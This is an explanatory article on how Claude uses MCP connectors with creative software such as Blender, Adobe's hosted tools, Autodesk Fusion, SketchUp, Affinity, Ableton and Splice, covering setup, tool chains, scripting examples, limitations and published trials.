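An add-on from one project generally won't work with a server from another. Glama gives the example of combining the official add-on with "blender-mcp-server", a separate project by Adam Djellouli. Both use port 9876, but they mark the end of a message differently, which causes errors that look like a bad connection, such as "Lost connection to Blender". Ahuja's add-on also uses port 9876 by default, so anyone running it alongside the official one has to change the port for one of them.

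### Changes with Blender 5.2

Blender has since released version 5.2, a long-term support (LTS) release. The official add-on works with it, according to Glama, whose third-party program was tested on that version. Users still have to install the add-on and server themselves. Blender lists the server as "Released" among its Lab projects, which start outside Blender's regular development plan.

For Claude, the main difference is that some of the Python commands have changed. A model learns from code that people have already published, most of it for older versions. For example, taosiuman lists a new way to set a value in a Geometry Nodes setup:

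```python
# Blender 5.1 and earlier
modifier["SocketName"] = 5.0

# Blender 5.2
modifier.properties.inputs.SocketName.value = 5.0
```

A script that worked in 5.1 can therefore fail in 5.2. Before writing a script, Claude can check the version and use the documentation tools to look up the current API in the Python reference.

Some additions in Blender 5.2 should help with the kinds of jobs Blender tested. Scripts can now go through all of a file's data-blocks in a single list, which simplifies renaming. They can also capture an image of the window without first saving it to disk, and read the messages that Blender shows the user. A new texture cache offers another answer to the untried prompt about scenes that run out of memory. According to taosiuman, it cuts memory use by 34% to 77% in scenes with many textures. A model trained before the release would have to find out about the cache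 from the manual.

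## Adobe: chaining tools that run on Adobe's servers

Through Adobe's connector, Claude calls ready-made functions on Adobe's servers, one after another, whereas for Blender it writes scripts. Each function takes a picture, video or document, changes it and returns a link to the new version. The user doesn't need Photoshop or any other Adobe program, but an edited photo comes back as a finished image with no layers to adjust.

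### What Adobe's agent does and what Claude does

Adobe says its "creative agent" powers the connector. This AI system handles jobs that need several tools, and it also runs Firefly AI Assistant. According to PetaPixel's *Claude AI Can Orchestrate Creative Workflows Across Adobe Apps*, the system chooses the tools and their order. The day before the release, Axios' *Adobe brings agentic AI to Firefly, with Claude next* (2026) called the Claude version "lighter-weight", with features that depend on what each chatbot supports.

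In Adobe's published skills, Claude does much of this work. It begins each job by calling "adobe_mandatory_init", and Adobe's server returns rules for handling files and guidance on choosing tools. The skill sets out the steps, and Claude interprets the request, asks for any missing information, picks the settings and makes every call. Adobe doesn't explain how much more planning its agent does.

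The wording of a request therefore matters. Adobe advises users to be more specific if Claude picks the wrong tool. It says "give me a 9:16 version of this video at 1080p with captions" works far more reliably than "resize this for social".

For photos, a large part of the job is turning words into numbers. In its skill for editing a batch of photos, Adobe gives Claude a list of common requests and the settings for each. Some examples:

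| Request | Settings |
|---|---|
| Warm and golden | Warmer colours, vibrance +15 |
| Bright and airy | Slightly warmer colours, brightness +15, vibrance +10, saturation −10 |
| Moody and cinematic | Cooler colours, contrast +25, saturation −20 |
| Recover blown highlights | Highlights −60 |
| Lift dark shadows | Darks +40 |

Saturation changes the strength of all colours, while vibrance mainly affects the weaker ones. For most looks, Claude also adds a preset, a saved combination of settings. It fetches the list of presets in the user's plan and classifies them by name, so "Sunset" counts as warm and "Vintage" as film. Two people with different plans can therefore get different pictures from the same request.

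### One portrait, from upload to download

The portrait skill that Adobe (2026) publishes has a fixed order: straighten, correct the tone, adjust, apply presets, blur and crop. The batch-editing skill follows the same order and gives the exact tools and settings. With those settings, a headshot that needs better lighting, a blurred background and a 4:5 crop would go through these steps:

1. **Upload.** Claude calls "asset_add_file", which opens a file picker in the conversation. The user selects the photo, and it goes to Adobe's storage. Claude receives a temporary link to it.
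2. **Straighten.** "image_auto_straighten" levels the picture and trims the empty corners that rotation leaves.
3. **Lighting.** "image_apply_auto_tone" corrects the tone automatically. If the user asked for a particular look, "image_apply_adjustments" then changes the colours, brightness and contrast, and a preset may follow.
4. **Background blur.** "image_apply_gaussian_blur" softens everything behind the person.
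5. **Crop.** "image_crop_and_resize" cuts the picture to the chosen shape, with the frame placed around the face.
6. **Save.** "asset_preview_file" shows the result, and Claude provides a download link. It can also put the photo on a Firefly Board, an online pinboard where the user can arrange and refine images.

The upload in step 1 is necessary even if the user has already attached the photo to the chat, because Adobe's tools can't open files in Claude's storage. Adobe marks this as critical in its resizing skill and shows Claude examples of file paths that will fail.

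The links hold the chain together. Here is the blur call, slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "name": "image_apply_gaussian_blur",
  "arguments": {
    "imageURIs": ["LINK-TO-TONED-PORTRAIT"],
    "options": { "blurRadius": 12, "blurTarget": "background" }
  }
}
```

Adobe's server replies with a new link:

```json
{
  "results": [
    { "success": true, "outputUrl": "LINK-TO-BLURRED-PORTRAIT" }
  ]
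}
```

Claude puts that link into the next call:

```json
{
  "name": "image_crop_and_resize",
  "arguments": {
    "imageURI": "LINK-TO-BLURRED-PORTRAIT",
    "options": { "output": "4:5", "fit": "reframe", "focus": "face" },
    "outputFileType": "jpeg"
  }
}
```

Claude only passes links along, so it can run this chain without looking at the photo. It's therefore up to the user to check whether the blur has spread into someone's hair.

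Each step also changes the pixels permanently. If Claude has raised the contrast by 25 and the user asks for more, the skill has Claude apply another 30 to the already edited picture. To undo the first change, Claude has to return to an earlier link and redo every later step. In Photoshop, the user could keep the contrast adjustment on its own layer and change it with a slider.

The tone, adjustment and crop steps each save the picture as a JPEG, which discards a little detail every time. This hardly matters for a social media post, but it could matter for a large print. Photoshop and Illustrator files lose more, because the resizing skill first converts them to JPEG, which merges all their layers into one flat image.

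### Larger batches

Most of these tools handle one photo at a time. Claude needs 51 calls to edit ten portraits, with ten each for straightening, tone, a preset, the blur and the crop, and one that adjusts the colours of all ten. Adobe estimates three to five minutes for six to ten photos and five to ten minutes for 11 to 20, or roughly half a minute per photo.

The batch-editing skill has Claude try the settings on a small copy of the first photo, show a before-and-after comparison and wait for the user to approve it. If the user changes the settings, Claude has to repeat the preview. This safeguard exists only in the skill's instructions, so a user who has the connector without the skill may not get a preview.

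If a step fails, Claude continues from the last good version and mentions the problem in its summary. It also skips any preset that the user's plan doesn't include, so a photo can come back without one of the requested edits. In long resizing jobs, the conversation may fill up before Claude has finished, and the user has to tell it to continue.

### Accounts, skills and the plugin

What a user can do depends on both the Adobe account and the Claude plan:

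| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| No Adobe account | About 40 tools, including those for basic photo editing |
| Free Adobe account | More tools, including video and Generative Expand; higher usage limits; cloud storage; work saved between sessions |
| Paid Adobe plan | A few further tools and some presets |
| Paid Claude plan | Cowork and Adobe's plugin |

Adobe doesn't give numbers for the usage limits or list the tools that need a paid Adobe plan. Guests who decide to sign in have to disconnect and reconnect the connector, then start a new chat.

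According to Adobe's *Prompts & workflows*, the company's skills cover six kinds of job: retouching portraits, editing photos in batches, resizing video clips, cutting long video recordings into short ones, filling in design templates, and adapting a post for several social networks.

Adobe says the template, social media and video skills need an Adobe account. It doesn't mention this for batch photo editing, but that skill is labeled "Signed-In required". Guests can probably rely only on portrait retouching.

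The plugin bundles the connector and skills, adds slash commands (typed shortcuts that start a task), and keeps the skills up to date. People on Claude's free plan can download the same skills from GitHub and upload them to Claude, but they have to check for new versions themselves. Users can run existing workflows on a phone, but they need the website or desktop application for the initial setup.

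### Missing functions

At launch, Claude could edit pictures through Adobe but couldn't create them. Adobe kept text to image, which makes a picture from a written description, for Firefly AI Assistant. It did the same with Generative Fill, which replaces a selected part of a picture with new content. Adobe also listed Replace Background among the assistant's functions. Claude could remove or blur a portrait's background, but couldn't have Adobe's AI generate a new one, such as an office.

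This restriction still applied to portrait retouching in late November 2026. The current skill rules out generative edits in Claude but permits a few in applications such as OpenAI's Codex, where the AI may remove dust spots from a wall or the sky. The AI may not edit faces, skin, hair or clothing in any application. Adobe says Claude doesn't "permit" generative AI, which suggests that the limit comes from the platform and not from Adobe's technology, but Adobe doesn't give a reason for it.

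Generative Expand, which extends a photo beyond its original edges, seems to be an exception. Adobe lists it among the tools for people who sign in. In its general guide to connectors, Adobe (2026) mentions generating new elements and replacing backgrounds, but the guide covers several AI platforms, and Adobe warns that the functions vary between them.

Video has a gap of its own. PetaPixel reported that the connector could automatically reframe horizontal footage for vertical formats. According to Adobe's resizing skill, automatic reframing isn't available in Claude yet, so users have to choose between black bars, cropping and stretching. With a standard 1920 × 1080 clip in a 1080 × 1920 frame, both of the usual choices are costly:

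- With black bars, the whole picture fits, but it fills only about 32% of the frame.
- With cropping, the picture fills the frame, but about 68% of it is gone.

Cropping works for a person who stays in the middle of the shot, but an editor would do better using Premiere for two people at opposite ends of a table.

### What Adobe has added

The biggest addition is Acrobat. Besides rearranging, editing and redacting PDFs, Claude can now annotate and summarize documents, according to Anthropic. The user can check a PDF in a viewer and refine a design in a live editor, both inside the conversation. Anthropic's list of tools also includes "convert_pdf_to_indd", for turning a PDF into an InDesign document.

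Adobe still advertises more than 50 tools for the connector, but the list of programs given with that figure leaves out Acrobat, so the current total may be higher.

The number of tools is also a poor measure of what Claude can create. At least 15 of them have names that begin with "asset", and these upload, find, preview, share or otherwise manage files. But both Acrobat tools on Anthropic's list have "proxy" in their names, which suggests that each passes requests on to several Acrobat functions.

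### Duke University's test

In June 2026, Stephen Toback of Duke University tried the connector with the photo tools available under the university's Adobe licence. He reported the results in *Adobe for Creativity in Claude*, a guide for Duke's staff and teachers.

The first job was to remove the background from a photo. The result was as good as Photoshop's, but Claude needed several steps for something that took a second in Photoshop.

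The second was closer to real design work. Toback wanted to cut two basketball players out of a photo, give them a gold colour treatment and place them on a background in Duke's shade of blue. Claude removed the background, but the later steps produced a solid blue rectangle. The process also took several messages, with a click in the file picker between attempts. Toback estimated that an intermediate Photoshop user could make the graphic in under a minute, and concluded that people who already have Photoshop gain nothing from doing this in Claude.

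Toback doesn't explain the failure. The outline of the players may have been lost between two steps. Without that outline, a tool that fills the background with blue would paint over the players too. A person working in Photoshop would see this at once and move the blue layer behind the players.

One person's trial can show that the connector fails on an ordinary job, but not how often. Toback doesn't give the exact prompts or mention whether a skill was installed. A skill might have helped, although none of Adobe's six is for combining a cut-out figure with a new background. The trial also took place five months before the live editor came out.

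The comparison with Photoshop is fair for Duke, where most staff have the program. It is less relevant to people who don't have Photoshop or who want the same correction on 30 photos. A single background removal is about the worst case for the connector, because the user has to upload a file and wait for several calls to do what takes one click in Photoshop.

Toback also found that most of the template features needed Adobe Express Premium, which Duke's licence doesn't include. The guide describes other functions as useful, such as cleaning up lecture recordings and producing certificates from a spreadsheet, but reports no trials of them.

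The favourable accounts are weaker evidence. Adobe shows examples that worked and gives no failure rate. PetaPixel's statement that the connector produces a "finished, production-ready image" closely follows Adobe's announcement, and PetaPixel didn't report testing the connector.

### Direct access to desktop programs

On 10 November 2026, at its MAX conference, Adobe (2026) previewed local MCP integrations that will let Claude and other AI agents work in Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects on the user's own computer. The agent will change the project file itself, so the user won't need to upload a copy.

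| | Hosted connector | Local access |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Functions from nine Adobe products, including Photoshop, Premiere, InDesign and Acrobat | Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects |
| Where the editing happens | Adobe's servers | The user's computer |
| What Claude changes | An uploaded copy | The project file |
| What the user gets back | For photos, a flat image | The same project, still editable |
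| Availability | Since April 2026 | Private beta planned for early 2027 |

The hosted connector doesn't include After Effects, Adobe's program for animation and visual effects. It does include InDesign and Lightroom, which aren't in the local preview.

For professionals, the main attraction is that the parts of a project stay separate. In a layered version of Duke's graphic, the players, the gold treatment and the blue background would each have their own layer. If Claude put the blue on top, the designer could quickly drag it to the bottom, and if the gold was too strong, they could weaken it without changing anything else. With a flat image, fixing either mistake would mean prompting again or starting over.

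The same applies to the other programs. Illustrator's vectors are shapes defined by mathematics, so a logo stays sharp at any size and a designer can still move a single curve. In Premiere, editors keep footage in bins, which work like folders, and arrange clips in sequences. If Claude cuts a scene half a second too early, the editor can restore the missing footage by dragging the end of the clip, which wouldn't be possible with an exported video.

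With the hosted connector, Claude can prepare material before the detailed work begins or adapt it at the end, whereas with local access, a designer and Claude could take turns on the same file for weeks. Adobe gives the example of an agent that reads a brief in Google Docs, works on the project and shares the result with colleagues in Slack.

Adobe doesn't say whether agents using the local integrations will choose from a fixed list of tools, as in the hosted connector, or run scripts, as in Blender. This choice will largely determine how much the agents can do. Guyot (2026) interviewed Adobe's technology chief, Ely Greenfield, for *« Vous restez notre client »* and noted that several questions remained open.

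Some coverage implied that the feature was already out. The summary of Hale (2026), *Adobe wants you to spend less time editing and more time creating*, said that Creative Cloud's most popular apps "can now be controlled" by an AI agent. Stout (2026), in *Adobe MAX 2026 Premiere updates*, more cautiously described the integrations as "in preview", with a release to Creative Cloud customers in early 2027. Even that description may be optimistic for most subscribers, because both Guyot and EconoTimes' *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud Apps* (2026) specify a private beta, in which the company normally decides who can take part.

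Adobe may have added to the confusion by announcing two similar things on the same day. Its own assistant became available in Premiere, Illustrator, InDesign, After Effects and the video-review service Frame.io. In Premiere, for example, it can apply an effect to every clip in a sequence. But EconoTimes points out that this assistant is separate from the local connections for other companies' agents.

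## Autodesk Fusion, SketchUp and Affinity: creating and changing design files

Claude can work on a project that is open in Autodesk Fusion or Affinity, which it can't yet do in Adobe's desktop programs. It changes the project by writing scripts, as it does in Blender. Claude also writes scripts for SketchUp, but they run on cloud servers and the user gets a new file each time.

### Fusion: four tools, one of which changes the design

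Fusion includes the MCP server but leaves it off by default. The user turns it on in Fusion's API preferences, installs the connector, and then checks that the port number in those preferences, normally 27182, matches the one in Claude's settings. According to Adom's *Fusion*, a technical guide based on live tests, Fusion discards the setting unless the user clicks Apply.

The server has four tools:

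| Tool | What Claude can do with it |
|---|---|
| fusion_mcp_read | List projects, find files by name, search the API documentation, take screenshots, read an open dialog box |
| fusion_mcp_execute | Run a Python script in the open design; open, save or close a document |
| fusion_mcp_update | Undo and redo |
| fusion_mcp_electronics_read | Read circuit diagrams, boards and component libraries |

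To create or change a part in Fusion, Claude has to write a script, which Fusion uses to calculate the geometry. Claude can look up the right commands first and take a screenshot afterwards from any of 11 directions. Autodesk's *Bringing Fusion onto Claude for Creative Work* (2026) stresses that engineering precision still comes from Fusion, but if Claude's script puts a hole in the wrong place, Fusion will make it there.

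Claude can do less with electronics. It can find every component and design rule violation on a circuit board. But Adom found no tool for moving a component or rerouting a connection, so the user has to make those changes in Fusion.

Anthropic mentions the required Fusion subscription in its April announcement, but its directory entry lists only the required software and settings. Someone who uses Fusion without paying could therefore follow every listed step and still be unable to connect.

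### A mounting plate with four holes

In *Introducing the Fusion MCP*, Krenisky (2026) describes the goal as getting from an idea to an "editable design". In CAD, how easily someone can edit a design depends largely on whether the model is parametric. A parametric model stores a shape along with the dimensions and steps that produced it. If an engineer changes a dimension, the program repeats the steps with the new number.

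Take a flat plate for mounting a piece of equipment, with a hole near each corner. It is 120 mm wide, 80 mm high and 6 mm thick, and the holes are 8 mm across. The centre of each hole should be 15 mm from the nearest edges. The engineer, or Claude, gives the important dimensions names and enters the horizontal distance between the holes as a formula:

hole_spacing = plate_width − 2 × edge_margin

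With a width of 120 mm and a margin of 15 mm, the spacing is 90 mm. Fusion stores the steps in order: draw the rectangle, give it thickness, cut the holes, round the corners. The drawing of the holes uses "hole_spacing", so changing that value moves the holes.

If the user then asks for a plate 160 mm wide, Claude can run a short script. This one is an illustration:

```python
import adsk.core, adsk.fusion

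def run(_context):
    app = adsk.core.Application.get()
    design = adsk.fusion.Design.cast(app.activeProduct)
    params = design.userParameters

    params.itemByName("plate_width").expression = "160 mm"

    spacing = params.itemByName("hole_spacing")
    print("New spacing:", spacing.value * 10, "mm")
```

The script changes only the width. Fusion calculates the new horizontal spacing, 160 − 2 × 15 = 130 mm, and rebuilds the plate. The vertical spacing stays at 50 mm because the height hasn't changed. In aluminium, the plate's mass rises from about 152 to 204 grams, and Claude can read the new mass from the model.

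The last line multiplies by ten because Fusion's API stores lengths in centimetres. This can easily cause errors in a script. If Claude had set the width's "value" to 160 instead of writing "160 mm", the plate would be 1.6 metres wide.

Claude could also have built the original plate with the number 90 in place of the formula. The two plates would look identical in a screenshot, but they behave differently when the width changes. The table assumes that the holes stay centred on the plate:

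| Plate width | Spacing with the formula | Hole centre to side edge, with the formula | Hole centre to side edge, with spacing fixed at 90 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mm | 90 mm | 15 mm | 15 mm |
| 160 mm | 130 mm | 15 mm | 35 mm |
| 100 mm | 70 mm | 15 mm | 5 mm |

In the bottom row, the fixed spacing leaves just 1 mm of metal between each hole and the side of the plate, and that strip would probably break.

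A fixed spacing is sometimes better than the formula. If the plate has to bolt onto a motor whose holes are 90 mm apart, the spacing must stay at 90 mm whatever the plate's width, and the formula would produce a plate that doesn't fit. Claude can't tell this from the plate alone. The user has to explain what the holes are for, ask for named dimensions, and then change one of them to see whether the right things move.

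### What comes out of Fusion, and what Autodesk's own trial found

Claude's changes appear in the design the user has open. Claude is supposed to save only when the user explicitly asks. To close a document with unsaved changes, the tool requires an input stating that the user agreed to save or discard them. Claude fills in that input itself, so it works as a reminder but can't prevent a mistake.

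Claude can also export a design as STL, STEP or F3D, according to Krenisky. The format affects how easily the design can be edited later. F3D is Fusion's own format and can keep the plate's formula and steps. STEP transfers exact shapes to other CAD programs but normally leaves out the steps. STL, common in 3D printing, describes only the surface, as a mesh of triangles.

Krenisky suggests that manufacturing engineers who receive a new version of an assembly ask Claude to compare it with the old one and report which parts are new and how dimensions, materials and masses have changed. Most of this comes directly from the CAD model, so an engineer can check it. In Krenisky's design-review example, Claude estimates the cost of a part by looking at it, guessing how a factory would make it and suggesting a rough price from general knowledge. These estimates are not reliable enough for a quotation.

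On 30 June 2026, Autodesk published a more demanding trial, *Build Your Own Fusion Add-ins with the Fusion MCP*, in which Claude Opus 4.8 built an add-in that cuts ventilation patterns. Autodesk used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, instead of Claude's desktop application, but connected it to the same Fusion server.

The first prompt asked for two patterns, lines and round holes, with controls for size and density. After a few minutes Claude had produced a working prototype, but it had two faults:

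- It slowed down badly as the vents became denser. Fusion has a setting that postpones recalculation until a script has finished its changes, and Claude hadn't used it. One further prompt about the slowdown fixed this.
- The line pattern began with a gap where the designer wanted an opening.

Either fault could occur without an error message. The first shows up only when someone tries a dense pattern, and the second only when someone looks at the result. Autodesk advises testing early, before Claude builds more functions on a mistake. Its account is useful because it includes the problems, but it covers only one add-in, which the company chose.

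Michael Frostbutter's fusion-cad-mcp handles script errors differently. It sits in front of Autodesk's server and replaces common scripts with 75 fixed tools that check their inputs. According to its Glama page, every free-form script is a chance to get Fusion's API wrong. Fixed tools can have bugs too, and testing this project in a live copy of Fusion revealed 17, which Frostbutter has corrected.

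Autodesk has since made the official server part of a larger group of servers. One of them, a hosted server called Fusion Data MCP, lets an AI model manage projects and invite collaborators, according to Autodesk. Autodesk's *Fusion Compute MCP Server Public Beta* describes another, which runs Fusion in the cloud without its usual interface. Users could eventually run long jobs without leaving a computer on.

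### SketchUp: a new file for every version

The SketchUp connector requires no installation. Users add it in Claude, sign in with a Trimble ID and describe the model they want. According to Trimble, Claude then builds it in a cloud-based version of SketchUp.

Claude loads the programming documentation with the "get_docs" tool, runs Python code with "evaluate_py" and saves the result with "save_model". According to SketchUp, Claude may run code once for each major part, such as the top and then the legs of a table. After each successful step, Claude records the objects in the model, their names and some statistics, which it can check before it continues. Anthropic's *Trimble SketchUp* lists "build_model" where Trimble's help page lists "evaluate_py". Trimble may have renamed or replaced the tool, but its help page doesn't mention a change.

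Claude returns a small preview picture and a link to a file in SketchUp's own format, SKP. The file opens in SketchUp on desktop, on the web or on an iPad. The preview shows the model from one fixed angle, so the user may not notice a gap at the back of a cabinet, for example, until they open the file.

The result is a "starting point," as Anthropic calls it. Claude builds with basic shapes and curved surfaces, and Trimble advises users to describe form and proportions instead of asking for a realistic picture. Claude can also sort the model into groups and components. Components make later editing easier because SketchUp applies a change in one copy to all the others. If Claude makes a table's four legs as copies of one component, the user can reshape them all at once.

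But a SketchUp model doesn't normally contain formulas like the one in the mounting plate. If the user pulled one side of that plate outwards by 40 mm, the holes would stay where they were. The user would have to move them by hand or have Claude build another version.

Precise requests help here too. In one of Trimble's examples, the user asks for a two-storey house with a gable roof on a base of 30 by 45 feet, then says the roof is too steep. If the roof spans the 30-foot side, it is 15 feet high at a slope of 12 inches per foot and 7.5 feet high at 6 inches per foot. A request to "bring it down" leaves Claude to pick something in between. Claude also works in inches unless the user asks for metric units, so someone who wants a 45 cm table but asks for one "45 high" could get one that is 45 inches (114 cm) high.

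### Can edits go back to Claude?

Claude can revise a SketchUp model repeatedly within one chat. According to Trimble, Claude keeps every version with a short summary of what changed, so the user can return to an earlier one. In a new chat, Claude starts with little knowledge of the earlier work. It doesn't store the models between sessions, so the user has to download any version they want to keep.

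Changes that the user makes in SketchUp are harder to pass back to Claude. None of the three tools is for opening an existing SKP file, and SketchUp describes the connector as a way to build new ones. The user can paste a screenshot into the chat to point out a problem, but a screenshot doesn't contain exact dimensions. If someone narrows a tabletop by hand and then asks Claude to add a shelf, Claude will probably add it to its own last version, which has the old, wider top. It therefore makes sense to finish revisions with Claude before starting detailed work in SketchUp.

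This way of working may also use up the free allowance of 30 models. Trimble doesn't specify whether revisions count toward it, but if they do, a table with five revisions would use six of the 30.

Trimble gives example prompts but doesn't report a success rate or describe any failed 3D models. It cautions that building models in several chats at once can make the results less stable. The help pages from 21 April and 20 August describe the same functions and limits. Both name Claude as the only AI model that SketchUp supports, although MCP would allow others.

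### Affinity: repetitive jobs as scripts

Affinity's connector, like Fusion's, uses a server inside the program. The user turns it on in Affinity's settings. Anthropic lists 11 tools:

| Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Run a script | execute_script |
| Look at the work | render_spread, render_selection |
| Look up commands and advice | list_sdk_documentation, read_sdk_documentation_topic, search_sdk_hints |
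| Use saved scripts | list_library_scripts, read_library_script, save_script_to_library |
| Add advice or report a problem | add_sdk_hint, report_sdk_issue |

SDK stands for software development kit, the commands and documentation that programmers use to extend Affinity. According to jablonkai's *affinity* skill, which its developer tested on version 3.2.3, running JavaScript scripts is the only way for other software to automate Affinity. The documentation is about 1.3 megabytes, or very roughly 300,000 tokens, so it is better for Claude to look up single topics than to read it all.

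Claude has no separate tools for adjusting, renaming or exporting, so it has to do these jobs by writing scripts. If a catalogue has 60 product photos that are all slightly too dark, Claude could brighten one, render the page to check the result and then apply the same setting to the other 59. The same script could rename the photo layers from a list of product codes, if the list is in the right order. Another script could export the finished pages.

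The catalogue remains an Affinity document, so the designer can keep editing it by hand. Unlike with SketchUp, Claude can then run another script on the edited version, because Claude and the designer work on the same open document. Thacker (2026) reported in *Canva releases Affinity 3.2* that a test version of the video editor DaVinci Resolve could import Affinity files and update the imported copies whenever the originals changed. If Claude corrects a name on a title card in Affinity, the correction can appear in the video without another export.

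### Custom features are saved scripts

In its announcement, Anthropic says the Affinity connector "generates custom features directly in the app". These features are scripts, not additions to Affinity's own code. A Hacker News commenter who appears to work on Affinity explained that Claude writes them with the program's SDK, and that users can save them, run them again and give them their own interface.

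For the catalogue, Claude could write a script that opens a dialog box with a brightness field and a button to apply it. It would save the script to Affinity's library, and the designer could run it from the Scripts panel the following month without asking Claude.

In *Affinity Scripting LookSee & Tools*, a developer called rabidgremlin tried this with Affinity 3.2, released in April 2026. The developer used OpenAI's Codex, which needed an extra program to connect to Affinity's server. The resulting script imports text in Markdown, a simple markup format, and matches its headings and other elements to Affinity's text styles. The user selects a text frame, runs the script and picks a file, which has to be on the desktop.

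The trial also turned up several shortcomings:

- The Scripts panel could run a script but not show its code. Users couldn't edit scripts there or write new ones.
- An AI model could add a script to the library but not delete one. The user had to do that in the panel.
- The documentation told the model to search for existing solutions with a tool called "search_sdk_skills", which didn't exist.
- A similar tool, "search_sdk_hints", did exist and was meant to draw on advice from millions of other sessions, but its results weren't very accurate.

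The hidden code was the most serious of these for a designer who wanted to reuse a script. If a script brightened photos by 15% and the designer wanted 10%, they could change it inside Affinity only by asking an AI model for a new version. The developer got around this by writing a small program that saves scripts from the library as ordinary files. Another independent tool, jirikrblich's *Affinity script manager*, lets people edit and share their scripts.

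La Rocco reported in *ProSuite* on 15 September 2026 that Affinity was getting a built-in scripting tool for drawing, photo and layout work. May's *Affinity 3.3 shows that Canva is serious about taking on Adobe* (2026) lists this "scripting studio" among the main additions in version 3.3. It should make saved scripts easier to manage, but rabidgremlin's trial came before this release. La Rocco also mentions preparing files for print as a job for the Claude connector.

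Affinity's core functions are free, and in April Thacker described the Claude connector as free while in beta. In October, Bergmann (2026) reported in *Affinity 3.3* that some of Affinity's AI tools now require a paid Canva plan, so Canva may eventually charge for the connector too.

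## Ableton, Splice and Resolume: manuals, sound samples and live visuals

Claude uses the Ableton connector to look things up in manuals and the Splice connector to find and download sound samples. Of the connectors for music and stage visuals, only the two for Resolume let Claude change a project that is open on the user's computer, as it can in Fusion and Affinity.

### Ableton: answers based on the manual

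An LLM can answer many questions about Ableton Live from its training data. But that data ends at a certain date, and the model may mix up versions of the program or invent a plausible-sounding setting. The Ableton connector reduces these errors through retrieval, which means searching documents for relevant passages and basing the answer on them.

Suppose a producer wants the bass to get quieter whenever the kick drum plays. The exchange would go roughly like this:

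1. Claude recognizes the technique as sidechain compression.
2. It calls "search_live_manual" with a phrase such as "compressor sidechain".
3. The connector returns matching passages from the manual.
4. Claude turns them into instructions for the producer's bass and kick drum.

Step 1 helps beginners, who may not know what the technique is called and so would struggle to find it by searching the manual by hand. If the producer uses Push, Claude can search that manual too. Anthropic says the connector also covers Ableton's portable instrument Move, its phone app Note, and Max for Live, a system for building instruments and effects inside Live.

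Retrieval only helps if the search finds the right passage. In November 2026, Ableton released a public test version of Live 13 with a new device called Drum Synth. Kirn (2026), in *Ableton Live 13 hands-on*, complained that an earlier Ableton device has almost the same name, which makes the two easy to confuse in Live's browser. A search of the documentation could also return the passage for the wrong device, and Claude would then base its instructions on that official text.

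The documents also go out of date. The connector makes no network requests of its own, so it presumably searches a bundled copy of the documentation. When Ableton changes a feature, that copy stays the same until the connector's developers release an update.

Claude also can't see the producer's project. If the bass still doesn't get quieter, the producer may have selected the wrong track as the trigger. Claude can suggest this as a likely cause, but the producer has to check.

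Schmahl's *Claude AI and Ableton Live* reports that the connector already works really well. The article describes four situations in which it might help but doesn't include Claude's answer to any of them, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. Schmahl describes adding the connector on Claude's website, but according to PromptArmor's *Ableton Knowledge Connector Risk*, the current version runs locally in the desktop application and joined the directory on 10 July 2026. It may therefore have replaced the April version.

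### Community projects that can change a song

The official Ableton connector can't open or change a music project, or listen to a mix. *Anthropic Just Connected Claude To Ableton*, an article from a seller of AI courses, warned that readers hoping Claude would fix a muddy mix were getting a "docs assistant". Claude can write a script for Live, but the user has to install it.

Independent developers have built servers that let Claude work inside Live. The best known is *AbletonMCP* by Siddharth Ahuja, who also made BlenderMCP. *You can now control Ableton Live using Claude AI* (We Rave You, 2025) reported that it was already available in March 2025. The user installs a Remote Script, a type of file that normally connects Live to hardware controllers, and the script carries out the commands Claude sends through the server. If a producer asks for reverb on the drums, Claude can load the effect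 itself, whereas with the official connector it can only explain how to add it. Claude can also create tracks, write notes, change the tempo and arrange a whole song. Large requests sometimes time out, and the project's instructions advise users to save their work before experimenting.

Murray's *Producer Pal*, another free project, runs as a Max for Live device. A user, Michael Freeman, used it with the AI model DeepSeek v4 to set up a synthesizer sound. According to the model's output, Live's API gave no access to the synthesizer's modulation matrix, which controls how one setting affects another. Murray looked into it and found that the API does seem to offer some access, which Producer Pal had not yet made available to the model. The output was therefore correct that the model lacked a tool for this, but probably wrong about why.

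These servers also let a model write music that it can't hear. In *Show HN*, bschoepke published the requests that produced a dance track in Live with OpenAI's Codex. The vocals came out too fast, the volume hardly varied, and a new part meant to enter after the drop contained no notes. bschoepke fixed these problems by listening and asking for changes, and later planned a device that would let the model analyse the sound. The model did better with notes, which Live stores as data. When bschoepke asked it to fix a discordant passage, it found clashing notes on three tracks.

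Ableton has since made such projects easier to build. In June 2026 it released a test version of a software kit for extensions that can read and rewrite a whole Live project. According to Ableton's *Extensions SDK*, people who can't program may be able to make a working extension with an AI assistant. But CDM advised beginners to wait, saying the kit requires coding experience that an LLM can't replace. Loophole, a new community project, uses the kit to connect AI models to Live. Extensions need Live 12 Suite, the most expensive edition, while AbletonMCP works with Live 10 or newer.

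### Splice: from a description to a sample

Splice doesn't explain how its search finds recordings that match a description. A common method is to convert each recording and description into a list of numbers, so that a dark guitar loop and the words "dark guitar loop" have similar lists. The search then returns the recordings whose lists are closest to the description's.

Claude can refine a request before sending it to Splice. Schmahl gives the example of vocal samples for a techno track at 138 beats per minute, in a key that works with D minor. Claude could include F major in the search because it has the same notes as natural D minor. Claude can also search for the kick, snare and hi-hat of a drum kit at the same time, as Splice demonstrates in its launch video.

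In *Stop losing hours in Splice search*, a newsletter for musicians who use AI, Chris also recommends giving Claude a picture, a video or a Wikipedia page and asking for sounds with the same mood. Claude presumably turns the material into a description first, so a poor result could come from Claude's interpretation or from Splice's search. The producer can check which by asking Claude what it searched for.

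Claude returns a list of matching samples or a link to a stack. Chris says users can preview sounds inside Claude, but Splice warns that most AI tools don't play audio and that users may have to open the links in a browser. Stacks go into the user's Splice library, and Claude can change their tempo or swap one layer for another. A stack can be built around an existing sample only if that sample is a loop rather than a one-shot, such as a single drum hit.

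| Action | Account | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search and build stacks | Free Splice account | Nothing |
| Download a new sample | Paid plan (Sounds+, Creator or Creator+) | One credit |
| Download the same sample again | Paid plan | No further credit |

A kit of 16 new drum sounds therefore costs 16 credits. Splice allows 100 downloads in any 24-hour period, enough for six such kits.

Anthropic describes the samples as royalty-free, so the producer doesn't owe the sample's maker a share of the song's income. Such licences usually allow commercial releases but don't grant exclusive use, so the same loop can appear in someone else's song. They also tend to forbid selling a sample on its own. Splice's help page for the connector covers credits and downloads but not licensing, so producers can check Splice's general terms before releasing a song.

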